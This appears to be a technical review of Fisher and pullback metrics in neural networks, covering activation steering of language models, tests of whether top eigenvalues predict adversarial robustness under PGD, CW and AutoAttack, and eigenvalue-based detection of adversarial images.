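Transformers and residual networks add each block's result to its input, so the Jacobian of a block is I + B instead of DW, where B is the derivative of the block's result. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write the metric of a language model in this layer-by-layer form. R would be far too large if it started with one column per possible token, so it is better to compute the metric on the final hidden state first, which is a 768 × 768 matrix for GPT-2-small, and carry a factor of that matrix.

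The recursion holds for one input at a time because D depends on the input. To get the averaged metric A, one has to run the recursion separately for every input and average the results at each layer. Averaging at one layer and pulling the average back to the next gives an incorrect matrix.

### What a direct perturbation means

The formula above adds dh after the activation function, which matters when a neuron is inactive. At the input (−1, 2), the example network has activities (0, 1). Adding 0.1 to the first neuron's activity raises the output by 0.3, even though no small change in the input can make that neuron active. If the 0.1 were added before the activation function, the ReLU would still give 0 and the output would not change. The top eigenvalue is 25 for perturbations after the activation function and 16 for perturbations before it (where the metric is DGD), so a reported eigenvalue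 should come with a statement of where the perturbation is added.

The metric also covers patterns of activity that no input could produce. In a layer with more neurons than the network has inputs, changing the input cannot move the activity in most directions, and the top eigenvector may lie mostly along those directions. Including them is appropriate for studying hardware faults or deliberate edits, but it can greatly overstate what an attacker could do by changing only the input. For the averaged metric A, dh must also be the same for every input, as before.

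### Perturbing two layers at once

Karakida and colleagues put the activities of the input and all the hidden layers into one long vector, so A has a block for each pair of layers. The diagonal blocks describe perturbations of a single layer, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how perturbations in two layers combine.

In the example at (1, 1), a change of (0.1, 0) in the input raises the output by 0.7, and a change of (0.1, 0) in the hidden layer raises it by 0.3. Here the hidden change comes on top of whatever the input change has already caused in that layer. Together they raise the output by 1.0, so the squared change is

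1.00 = 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.42

The diagonal blocks contribute 0.49 and 0.09 to the squared change. The remaining 0.42 is 2dxᵀA⁰¹dh, where A⁰¹ is the off-diagonal block for the input and the hidden layer. This block is the outer product of the two gradients, (7, 4) and (3, 4), and has rows (21, 28) and (12, 16). If the hidden change has the opposite sign, the two effects partly cancel and the squared change is 0.16.

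With many inputs, the block is the average of these outer products. It is close to zero if the two layers' effects on the output reinforce each other for some inputs and cancel for others.

Leaving out the off-diagonal blocks can make a network look less sensitive than it is. The full metric in the example has a top eigenvalue of 65 + 25 = 90, but the diagonal blocks alone would give 65. In general, the top eigenvalue of the full metric is at least the largest of the diagonal blocks' top eigenvalues and at most the sum of those eigenvalues.

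### Comparing layers

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its activity by the same number. Multiplying all of a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, the activities become (10, 20) and the gradient becomes (0.3, 0.4). The hidden layer's top eigenvalue falls from 25 to 0.25, while the input's stays at 65.

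The metric is still correct, because a change that used to have size 0.1 now has size 1 and moves the output by the same amount as before. But the eigenvalue depends on the perturbation's units, as it does for pixels.

A simple remedy is to measure each neuron's change relative to the typical size sᵢ of its activity, such as its root mean square over a dataset. If S is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, the metric for relative changes is SGS. Using one typical size for the whole layer takes less computation. The table compares the metrics for the example, taking the activities at (1, 1) as typical.

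| Neurons rescaled | Activities | Top eigenvalue | Relative to the layer's typical activity | Relative to each neuron's typical activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 2) | 25 | 62.5 | 73 |
| Both, by 10 | (10, 20) | 0.25 | 62.5 | 73 |
| Only the first, by 10 | (10, 2) | 16.1 | 837 | 73 |

The three versions of the network compute the same function, but only the last column is the same for all three. A single scale per layer is safe only if all the layer's neurons have been rescaled by the same factor.

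The standard deviation can replace the root mean square, and is the better choice for a neuron whose activity stays near 100 and varies by about 1. A change of 100 would be far outside that neuron's normal operation, but typical by the root mean square. The root mean square is more suitable for errors proportional to the activity, such as rounding errors.

This correction can change which layer appears most sensitive. For a random ReLU network with ten layers of weights, equal widths, one output, no biases and weight variance σ_w² = 3, the formulas for wide random networks give a top eigenvalue at a single input of about 115 for the input layer and 3 for the last hidden layer. The input layer therefore appears 38 times as sensitive. But the mean squared activity grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, so it is 38 times larger in the last hidden layer than in the input layer. Relative to typical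 activity, the top eigenvalue is about 115 for every layer.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. Any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activities leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layers undo it. Such a transformation can mix neurons as well as rescale them. A ReLU layer allows only rescaling and reordering, but mixing is possible where later layers apply linear maps to the activities.

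Rescaling each neuron separately cannot correct for mixing between neurons. One solution is to report the eigenvalues of GΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activities over the data. If an invertible matrix T transforms the activities, GΣ becomes T⁻ᵀ(GΣ)Tᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues. The size of a perturbation is then measured relative to the layer's natural variation in that direction. In a linear network, the nonzero eigenvalues of GΣ are the same at every layer, because natural variation in the input produces exactly the natural variation in each later layer. Any differences in these eigenvalues between layers are therefore due to nonlinearity.

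### Metrics pulled back from a hidden layer

Many papers that mention a "pullback metric" and "hidden layers" compute how strongly a change in the input affects the hidden activities, rather than the network's sensitivity to changes in those activities. Their metric is BᵀB, where B is the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input, so it doesn't depend on the layers after the hidden layer.

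In the example at (1, 1), B has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so BᵀB has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the output weights (3, 4) with (1, −1) doesn't change this metric. But the output near (1, 1) is then −x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁, even though changing x₁ moves the hidden layer more than changing x₂ does. So a large BᵀB is not evidence that the output is sensitive.

In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this metric to study how training changes hidden layers. They measured the volume element, which is the square root of the metric's determinant and gives the factor by which the network scales the volume of a small region of input space. When a layer collapses some input dimensions, the determinant is zero, so they multiplied the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues instead.

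In an infinitely wide hidden layer with random weights, the volume element depends only on the length of the input, so it is unrelated to the classes. After training on a two-dimensional task with a wavy class boundary, the volume element was largest near the boundary. For one hidden layer, the metric is a sum over neurons of φ′(u)² times the outer product of the neuron's weight vector with itself. If φ is a sigmoid, each neuron contributes most at its threshold, where φ is steepest, so stretching near the boundary suggests that training has moved thresholds there.

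The pattern also appeared for MNIST and for ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Along a line from an image of one class to an image of another, the volume element peaked near the point where the predicted class changed, and the contrast was greater in later blocks of the network. The networks also stretched regions near boundaries they had misplaced. Among networks trained without labels, those trained with Barlow Twins showed the pattern, but those trained with SimCLR did not show it clearly.

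These experiments support the claim about boundaries, but only on lines and planes through input space, where most points are blends of images rather than realistic images. The volume element is also a poor substitute for the top eigenvalue. In the ResNet's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons, stretching every direction by 1 percent more multiplies the volume element by about 163, while a hundredfold increase in a single eigenvalue multiplies it by only ten. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether stretching near boundaries helps a network generalise or makes it too sensitive to small changes.

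Two studies from December 2025 examine what purpose the stretching serves. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small networks to turn two continuous variables into on/off values and combine them with a logical operation. The hidden layer's metric stretched space wherever either variable switched between on and off, while the output's metric stretched it only near the final decision boundary.

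The difference is clearest for AND. If one variable is off, switching the other doesn't change the correct answer, but the hidden layer still responds strongly. For XOR, every switch changes the answer, so the two sets of boundaries coincide.

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, extended the method to recurrent networks, whose activity develops over time. The metric at each moment is AᵀA. Here A is the derivative of the network's state with respect to the input variables, which starts at zero and follows a differential equation as the network runs. In a task where the context determined which of two inputs mattered, the network's response to the irrelevant input shrank over time. The same perturbation can therefore affect a recurrent network's state differently depending on when one measures the effect. Both studies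 use the metric to explain how networks compute, not to predict attacks.

### Metrics on the features of large models

In 2026, several groups used the outputs of trained transformers to define metrics on the models' hidden activities. Most of this work on language models concerns steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activities to change its behaviour. For example, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) steers a model's answers from one day of the week to another.

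| Study | What changes | Output | Degenerate directions | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bond and colleagues | Features of vision transformers | Depth map, point cloud, camera pose or image embedding | Keep the top directions and add a small constant to every eigenvalue | Discarding parts of an image |
| Wang and colleagues | Activities in three language models | Next-token probabilities | Add a term that adapts to the eigenvalues | Side effects of steering |
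| Oozeer and colleagues | Activities in Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities of a few chosen tokens | Add a small constant | Success and naturalness of steering |
| Picozzi | Activities in 11 language models | Next-token probabilities | Add a matrix that transforms with the activities | Predicted against actual divergence |
| Cavanagh and colleagues | Prompt embeddings in two language models | Next-token probabilities | Leave them at zero length | Effect of rewording |

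None of these main tests measures resistance to an optimised attack.

Oozeer and colleagues measure output changes by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For small changes, its square is one eighth of dhᵀG dh, where G is the Fisher metric for the chosen tokens, so the two measures rank directions the same way. They train a separate network to imitate the output distances instead of computing the Jacobian, so their metric only approximates the pullback.

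Steering uses the inverse of the metric G. If q is the gradient of the score that a researcher wants to raise, the step that achieves a given rise with the least overall change in the output is proportional to G⁻¹q. But G has no inverse if it has degenerate directions, where its eigenvalues are zero. Adding αI to G, with α > 0, solves this. It raises every eigenvalue by α and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the most sensitive direction stays the same. If α is small, though, the step can go a long way in directions with tiny eigenvalues, and the first-order approximation may fail over that distance.

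A fixed α also brings back the scale problem. Wang and colleagues adapt α to the eigenvalues, so rescaling the whole layer has no effect. Picozzi adds αR and transforms the matrix R along with the activities. The steering direction then stayed the same to within 10⁻¹² under changes of coordinates, but resetting R to the identity changed the direction substantially. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the added term by considering only directions along a surface that contains the hidden states, and requires the metric to be positive there. This works only if one can identify the surface.

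For small perturbations, the metric predicts output changes well even in the middle of a large network. Picozzi took 99 measurements in models with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. The median ratio of actual to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. In GPT-2-small, Wang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions was between 2 and 17 percent of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. They also report that the metric differs by more than 97 percent from the nearest multiple of the identity, but this is largely the same finding. For a matrix with M eigenvalues, that difference is √(1 − r/M), where r is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. A ten-class classifier with 768 hidden neurons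 has r ≤ 10 under the logit metric, so its difference is at least 99.3 percent even before training.

The best evidence that the metric helps with steering comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced it with the identity and kept the rest of the method. This increased unwanted changes in the output by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2-small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. In the two larger models, these figures are for early and middle layers, and the benefit was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested. Comparisons with other steering methods gave factors of up to 6.5, but those methods differ from theirs in more than the metric.

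Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Bond and colleagues measured how much of the total squared sensitivity in these models lay in the top 20 of nearly 200,000 feature directions. The share depended heavily on the choice of output. It was about 96 percent for the depth map of one model but 33 percent for the image embedding of another. Keeping only those 20 directions would therefore be a good approximation in the first case but would discard two thirds of the squared sensitivity in the second.

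They then used the metric to decide which tokens a model could do without. Merging the least important 20 percent of the tokens into others changed the image embedding about 14 times less than merging randomly chosen ones, although classification accuracy hardly differed between methods. For depth maps, removing half of the tokens added 25 percent less error than ToMe, an existing method, but only 6 percent less than removing tokens at random. When they removed just 5 percent, removing tokens at random added less error. This is probably because the sensitive directions for depth are spread almost evenly over all the tokens, so few tokens are clearly unimportant.

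In the study closest to a robustness test, Cavanagh and colleagues perturbed a language model's input instead of its hidden neurons. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each, every one with a single token changed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a distance based on the Fisher metric had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual change in the next-token probabilities, compared with 0.21 for Euclidean distance. The Fisher-based distance's advantage was greatest for messages that chatbots often mishandle and for manipulative ones, such as attempts to override the system's instructions.

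However, the distance that reached 0.84 adds up lengths along the path from the original prompt to the edited one, so computing it involves running the model on the edited prompt, which already gives the actual change in the output. The result shows that the metric describes the model's sensitivity well, but a useful forecast would have to use only the metric at the original prompt, which Cavanagh and colleagues also consider. The rewordings were also a fixed set of substitutions, not the result of a search for the most damaging one.

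## Testing the eigenvalues against attacks

The top eigenvalue at an input describes how very small perturbations affect the predicted probabilities, whereas robustness concerns how far the input has to move before the predicted class changes. Experiments are needed to test whether the eigenvalue predicts that distance. Within one network, inputs with larger eigenvalues tend to be easier to attack. The evidence that eigenvalues correctly rank different networks by robustness is much weaker.

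### What to compare

A test within one network compares the eigenvalue at each of many inputs with the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for that input. A test across networks compares each network's average eigenvalue with the average length of those perturbations, or with the success rate of an attack of fixed size.

No practical method finds the exact smallest perturbation in a large network. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on its size, so weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are, as Goodfellow points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, networks trained by one method kept 51 percent accuracy under 50-step projected gradient descent (PGD) but only 42 percent under AutoAttack.

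AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is the usual set of attacks for testing robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks: two versions of PGD with different losses, one that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published defences and, for all but one, found lower accuracy than originally reported.

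Success rates at a fixed perturbation size can also be too high to distinguish networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without robust training below 10 percent accuracy. The size of the smallest successful perturbation still differs between such networks. A good way to estimate it is to run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a similar combination of attacks as its reference for judging individual attacks.

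### The top eigenvector as an attack

Zhao and colleagues first tested the eigenvector by measuring how far an image had to move along it before the prediction changed. They did the same for the gradient of the loss, which is the simplest attack direction. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Network | Mean length, loss gradient | Images fooled | Mean length, top eigenvector | Images fooled |
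| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 95.0% | 1.80 | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shortened VGG | 1.11 | 95.2% | 1.06 | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The eigenvector was better on all three datasets, by 15 percent on MNIST, 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and only 2 percent on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 difference is small enough to depend on how failed attacks are counted in the mean.

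The differences should be small, because the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric and the loss gradient are nearly parallel when two classes have almost all of the probability. The metric is then p₁p₂ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits, and both directions are parallel to g.

With more than two classes, the loss gradient and the top eigenvector can point in different directions. Suppose the true class has a probability of 90 percent and two wrong classes have 5 percent each. A unit step along the first axis raises the first wrong class's logit by 2 relative to the true class, and a unit step along the second axis raises the second wrong class's logit by 1. The loss gradient points along (2, 1), which raises both wrong classes' logits. The top eigenvector lies within about two degrees of the first axis, which leads to the wrong class that is easier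 to reach. If the logits are linear in the input, the prediction changes after a step of 1.62 along the gradient or 1.45 along the eigenvector.

In this example, an even simpler method finds the best direction. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between the true class's logit and that class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. It then moves the input towards the class with the smallest result. This method uses the same class gradients as the metric. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, works in roughly this way, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Their experiment therefore shows that the eigenvector is a slightly better direction than the loss gradient, but not that it is close to the best available.

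They also tested whether perturbations computed on one MNIST network fooled another. On average, perturbations from two ordinary networks fooled two adversarially trained ones 23 percent of the time, while perturbations from the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 81 percent of the time. They had no firm explanation for the difference.

In a separate test, Tron and colleagues compared the eigenvector attack with a two-step version on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The two-step version takes part of the step, recomputes the metric there and follows the new top eigenvector for the rest. It fooled the network more often, with little gain at small perturbation sizes and more at intermediate ones. This is what one would expect if the eigenvector at the original input is accurate only near that input.

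Their two-dimensional example, in which a network learns the XOR function, shows how a straight step can fail to change the predicted class. XOR gives opposite corners of a square the same label, so near the middle, a step in the most sensitive direction can cross the region of the other class and end back in the original one.

### The optimality theorem

Zhao and colleagues support their attack with a theorem that the top eigenvector is "optimal", meaning that the network preserves the perturbation's length, measured by the Fisher metric on the input and on the output. The theorem assumes that JJᵀ is invertible, where J is the Jacobian of the class probabilities.

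That assumption never holds for a softmax classifier, because the gradients of the probabilities sum to zero. Leaving out one probability would usually fix this.

The definition of "optimal" is a more serious problem. Under a pullback metric, the network preserves the length of every small perturbation by construction. The proof uses only the fact that the top eigenvector is perpendicular to the kernel. The loss gradient is also perpendicular to the kernel, since it is a multiple of a row of J. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the eigenvector to the gradient, and the real justification for the eigenvector is still that it maximises the quadratic form.

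### Eigenvalues and distances within one network

For 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues plotted the length of the smallest successful perturbation against the top eigenvalue. The length fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. They judged this from the plot and gave no correlation coefficient.

A short calculation suggests where the straight line comes from. When two classes dominate, let m be the difference between their logits (the logit margin), and let g be its gradient. The estimated distance to the boundary is r = m/‖g‖. The top eigenvalue is λ = p₁p₂‖g‖², and p₁p₂ is close to e⁻ᵐ once m exceeds about 3. Eliminating m gives

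r ≈ (2 ln ‖g‖ − ln λ) / ‖g‖

If ‖g‖ is similar for all inputs, r falls linearly with ln λ. The same line would appear if the inputs differed only in their logit margins, which take a single forward pass to compute. When the gradient's length varies too, the eigenvalue can rank inputs wrongly:

| Logit margin | Gradient length | Top eigenvalue | Estimated distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
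| 6 | 2 | 0.0099 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.047 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0045 | 1 |

Of the first two inputs, the one with the larger eigenvalue is closer to its boundary, as expected. The third input's eigenvalue is ten times the fourth's, but its boundary is three times as far away.

An input-by-input test should therefore check whether the eigenvalue predicts distance to the decision boundary better than the logit margin does. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), the margin's correlation with that distance reached 0.86 in some adversarially trained networks. The ratio m/‖g‖ is another natural baseline, since it estimates the distance directly.

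The metric's low rank also limits what it can reveal about a single input. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations for each of 100 test images. With ten classes, the Fisher metric has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. On average, at most 18 percent of each perturbation's squared length can lie in the space spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors, so most of the perturbations must lie mainly in the kernel. Such attacks can still work if they are long enough, or because the network is not linear.

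### Two scores for a whole network

Zhang and colleagues turn the top eigenvalue λ(x) into a score for a network by averaging over N inputs in two ways:

R_norm = (1/N) Σ λ(x), R_spec = (1/N) Σ 1/λ(x)

A robust network should have a low R_norm and a high R_spec, but the two measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. For example, if one network has an eigenvalue of 1 at each of two inputs and another has eigenvalues of 0.001 and 3, the first is more robust by R_norm (1 against 1.5) and the second by R_spec (500 against 1).

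They relate λ to the Lipschitz constant L(x), which is the largest value of the Jacobian's norm ‖J‖ in a neighbourhood of x. The norm here is the largest factor by which J stretches any perturbation. Since the top Fisher eigenvalue is at most half the top logit eigenvalue, which is ‖J‖²,

λ(x) ≤ ½ L(x)²

A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees a small eigenvalue λ, but the converse is not true, because λ also shrinks when the network is confident.

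Their measurements don't fit this inequality easily. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the mean of λ was 0.77 and the mean of L was 0.29. The inequality then requires the mean of L² to be at least 1.54, about 18 times the square of the mean of L, which would take a very uneven distribution. More likely, they computed L from the probabilities or the loss rather than the logits. They also report an L of 0.0 on MNIST and mention that the loss is flat there.

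Across individual inputs, the reciprocal eigenvalue had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with a robustness measure based on L. Both quantities come from the same derivatives, so their correlation is not evidence that either one predicts attacks.

### The relation to CLEVER

CLEVER is an earlier score that does not depend on any particular attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a guarantee. If the network predicts class c, no perturbation shorter than

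min over j ≠ c of (z_c − z_j) / L_j

can change the prediction, where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of z_c − z_j. For a perturbation measured by Euclidean length, L_j is the largest gradient length in the region considered. CLEVER estimates it by sampling gradients at random points around the input and fitting an extreme-value distribution, the kind that statisticians use to estimate maxima from samples. A higher score means a more robust input.

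CLEVER thus estimates a distance, whereas λ measures a rate of change. If two classes dominate and the gradient is nearly constant, CLEVER is about m/‖g‖ and λ is about e⁻ᵐ‖g‖², so

λ ≈ m² e⁻ᵐ / CLEVER²

Two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can therefore have very different eigenvalues if their margins differ.

The "CLEVER" column in Zhang and colleagues' tables gives only the largest sampled gradient length. Unlike the original CLEVER score, it does not divide the margin by this length, so lower values are better. Its agreement with R_norm is again between two measures of the gradient, and does not show that the original CLEVER score would agree with R_norm.

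CLEVER isn't a guarantee either, because sampling can miss the largest gradient. Goodfellow shows that the score overestimates the distance when a defence hides a network's useful gradients. A follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), adapts the score to defences that apply a non-differentiable transformation to the input, by replacing the transformation with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

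### Before and after adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a short perturbation that closes the logit margin. With adversarial training, R_norm fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and CW's success rate fell from 93.6 to 29.6 percent.

They point out that the reductions are nearly equal, at 66 and 68 percent, but the close match with CW's success rate is probably a coincidence, because the eigenvalue measures squared change. Its square root, the corresponding sensitivity, fell by 41 percent, almost as much as L (42 percent) and the values in their CLEVER column (43 percent).

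PGD still succeeded on 86.7 percent of the images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, even though the network's mean top eigenvalue had fallen by two thirds. The paper gives this result little weight because the network had trained against a different attack. But an attack that the network has not trained against is more informative about its robustness.

The two attacks also differ in size. PGD could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels, and in a colour image of that size, such a change has a Euclidean length of up to 12. With an eigenvalue of 0.82, the quadratic formula would give a divergence of about 60 for a step of that length along the top eigenvector, which corresponds to a probability falling from nearly 1 to about 10⁻²⁶. The formula is meaningless at that distance. They report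 a negligible approximation error, but they divide the error by the eigenvalue, not by the divergence that the formula predicts.

### Four architectures

Zhang and colleagues also try to predict robustness from a network's architecture alone. By the chain rule, ‖J‖ is at most the product of the norms of the layers' Jacobians. They derive such a bound for each of four architectures and use the bounds to rank the architectures by expected robustness. They then measure CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on CW examples.

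| Network | Predicted rank (1 = weakest) | R_norm | R_spec | CW success | PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 1 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | 2 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 4 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |

VGG16, predicted to be the second weakest, was the strongest by every measure. ViT-B-16, a vision transformer predicted to be the strongest, was the weakest under PGD. The paper nonetheless calls the theoretical trend "largely consistent" with the measurements. A random ranking of the networks would order three of the six pairs correctly on average. The predicted ranking agrees with the CW results on three pairs and with the PGD results on two.

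The bounds don't support the predicted order. They depend on the norms of the weight matrices, which the architecture does not determine. If every norm is 1, the bound on ‖J‖ is 1 for VGG16, 2,048 for ResNet-18, about 10⁸ for ViT-B-16 and about 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121. The bounds would then rank VGG16 as the most robust, which matches the experiment. The published order seems to follow the number of layers instead. Even if the upper bounds were ordered correctly, the quantities they bound could be in a different order.

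The bound for the transformer also contains an error. The derivation uses a norm of 1 for the attention matrix because each row sums to 1, but the row sums limit only the eigenvalues, not the norm. If all n tokens attend to a single token, the norm is √n, or about 14 for the 197 tokens of ViT-B-16.

The measured eigenvalues do better than the prediction. R_norm orders five of the six pairs of networks the same way as CW and four the same way as PGD. R_spec matches CW on all six pairs and PGD on five. But four networks are too few for this to mean much. A random order would match on at least five of the six pairs one time in six, and on all six one time in 24, and two scores and two attacks make four comparisons. Three of the six pairs involve VGG16, which was far ahead on both scores. Among the other three networks, R_norm matches PGD on only one pair of three.

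The samples were probably small as well. The paper describes samples of 500 images, but the success rates in this comparison fit much smaller numbers. ResNet-18's rates of 22.97 and 89.19 percent match 17 and 66 out of 74 images. The rates for DenseNet121 fit 77 images and those for VGG16 fit 84. These counts suggest that each network was given about 100 test images and that the success rates cover only the images it classified correctly. With 74 images, the standard error of ResNet-18's CW success rate is about five percentage points, and its difference from VGG16's rate is within sampling error.

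### Different datasets, different answers

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements for ResNet-18 on other datasets, including chest X-rays.

| Dataset | R_norm | R_spec | CW success | PGD success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 5.95 | 36.28 | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.44 | 95.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.69 | 62.1% | 94.8% |

The X-ray network is the least robust of the three by R_norm but the most robust by R_spec. The R_spec result matches CW, while PGD succeeds so often that it hardly distinguishes the three networks. R_norm also doesn't match CW in a comparison of CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. R_norm was higher on CIFAR-10 (0.82 against 0.51), but CW succeeded more often on Tiny-ImageNet (38.6 against 29.6 percent).

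R_spec agrees with CW in all these comparisons, possibly because both depend heavily on confidence. Confident predictions have tiny eigenvalues, which dominate the mean reciprocal. They also tend to have large logit margins, which CW may have been unable to close in its 20 small steps. If so, a longer CW attack would weaken the agreement.

R_spec looks like a much worse predictor of robustness on MNIST. It was 35.7 for ViT-B-16 and 5.1 for VGG16, so the transformer should have been more robust. But PGD attacks succeeded on 89 percent of images against the transformer and 1 percent against VGG16. This comparison assumes that both sets of results come from the same ordinarily trained networks.

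Comparisons across datasets are hard to interpret because the images, the number of classes and the network's confidence all change together. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the data as one of their method's limitations.

### Comparisons with more networks

Wei and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Zhang study, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained the same architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in six ways, and ran AutoAttack, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean length of 0.5, which matches how the metric measures perturbations. SPP and SCP are their own training methods.

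| Training method | Median top eigenvalue | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under 10-step CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCP | 0.029 | 70.5% | 55.3% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 70.2% | 60.3% |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 64.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 64.1% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.9% | 48.7% |

SCP and SPP, the two networks with the smallest eigenvalues, are the most robust. A smaller eigenvalue goes with higher AutoAttack accuracy in 11 of the 15 pairs of networks, but in only two of the six pairs among the four existing methods. Of those four, TRADES has the largest eigenvalue but the highest AutoAttack accuracy. SPP's eigenvalue is four times that of SCP, yet the two are almost equally accurate under AutoAttack, and SPP is more accurate under CW. SCP trains on perturbations along the top eigenvector, so its small eigenvalue may partly reflect the training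 target.

The independent comparisons from 2025 and 2026 test other scores, but they show what a convincing result would look like. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared a score called RDI with AutoAttack on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82, so the two methods put about 41 of the 45 pairs of networks in the same order. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) ranked networks by how closely their input gradients follow the visible structure of the image, and also checked the ranking against attacks.

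Two studies examine quantities closer to the metric. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed provable upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants and found that they agreed with robustness under PGD, but it compared only two networks, one of them trained with a Jacobian penalty. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested many more networks, comparing the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with the results of several attacks on every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small image classifiers. The square of that norm is the sum of the logit metric's eigenvalues, so the same design would also suit a test of the top eigenvalue.

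Zhang and colleagues leave RobustBench to future work, partly because testing hundreds of large networks would take a lot of compute. Testing ten networks would be feasible. With ten classes and 500 images per network, it would take 50,000 image gradients, about as many as one pass through CIFAR-10's training set.

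## Detecting attacked inputs

Zhao and colleagues use the eigenvalues both to carry out attacks and to detect them. If adversarial images have unusually large eigenvalues, a system can flag them before acting on the prediction. Their detector worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about the detector has simple ways to lower the eigenvalues, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it against such an attacker.

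### Why an attack can raise the eigenvalues

Many attacks look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so they stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the probabilities change fastest. With two classes, the top Fisher eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is either class's probability and g is the gradient of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.0099 when one class has probability 0.99 to 0.25 at the boundary, which multiplies the top eigenvalue by about 25 if g stays the same.

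Some natural images also lie near a decision boundary. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 would have a large eigenvalue even without an attack, so a detector might flag it.

Much of the signal may come from the network's confidence alone. At constant confidence, the gradient g would have to become five times as long to raise the eigenvalue 25-fold. In a linear two-class classifier, g is the same for every input, so the eigenvalue ranks inputs exactly as confidence does.

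Zhang and colleagues consider the metric's dependence on confidence an advantage over measures that use only the gradient. For detection, however, the metric is worth the extra computation only if attacked inputs differ from normal ones in their gradients as well as in confidence.

### A detector that uses the eigenvalues

Zhao and colleagues feed the top 20 eigenvalues to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They train it to separate adversarial images from harmless ones, which are either unmodified or altered with random noise. They included the noisy images because a network should tolerate random noise, so a detector should not treat it as an attack. Since MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes, at most nine of the 20 eigenvalues can be nonzero, and the other eleven are zero or rounding error.

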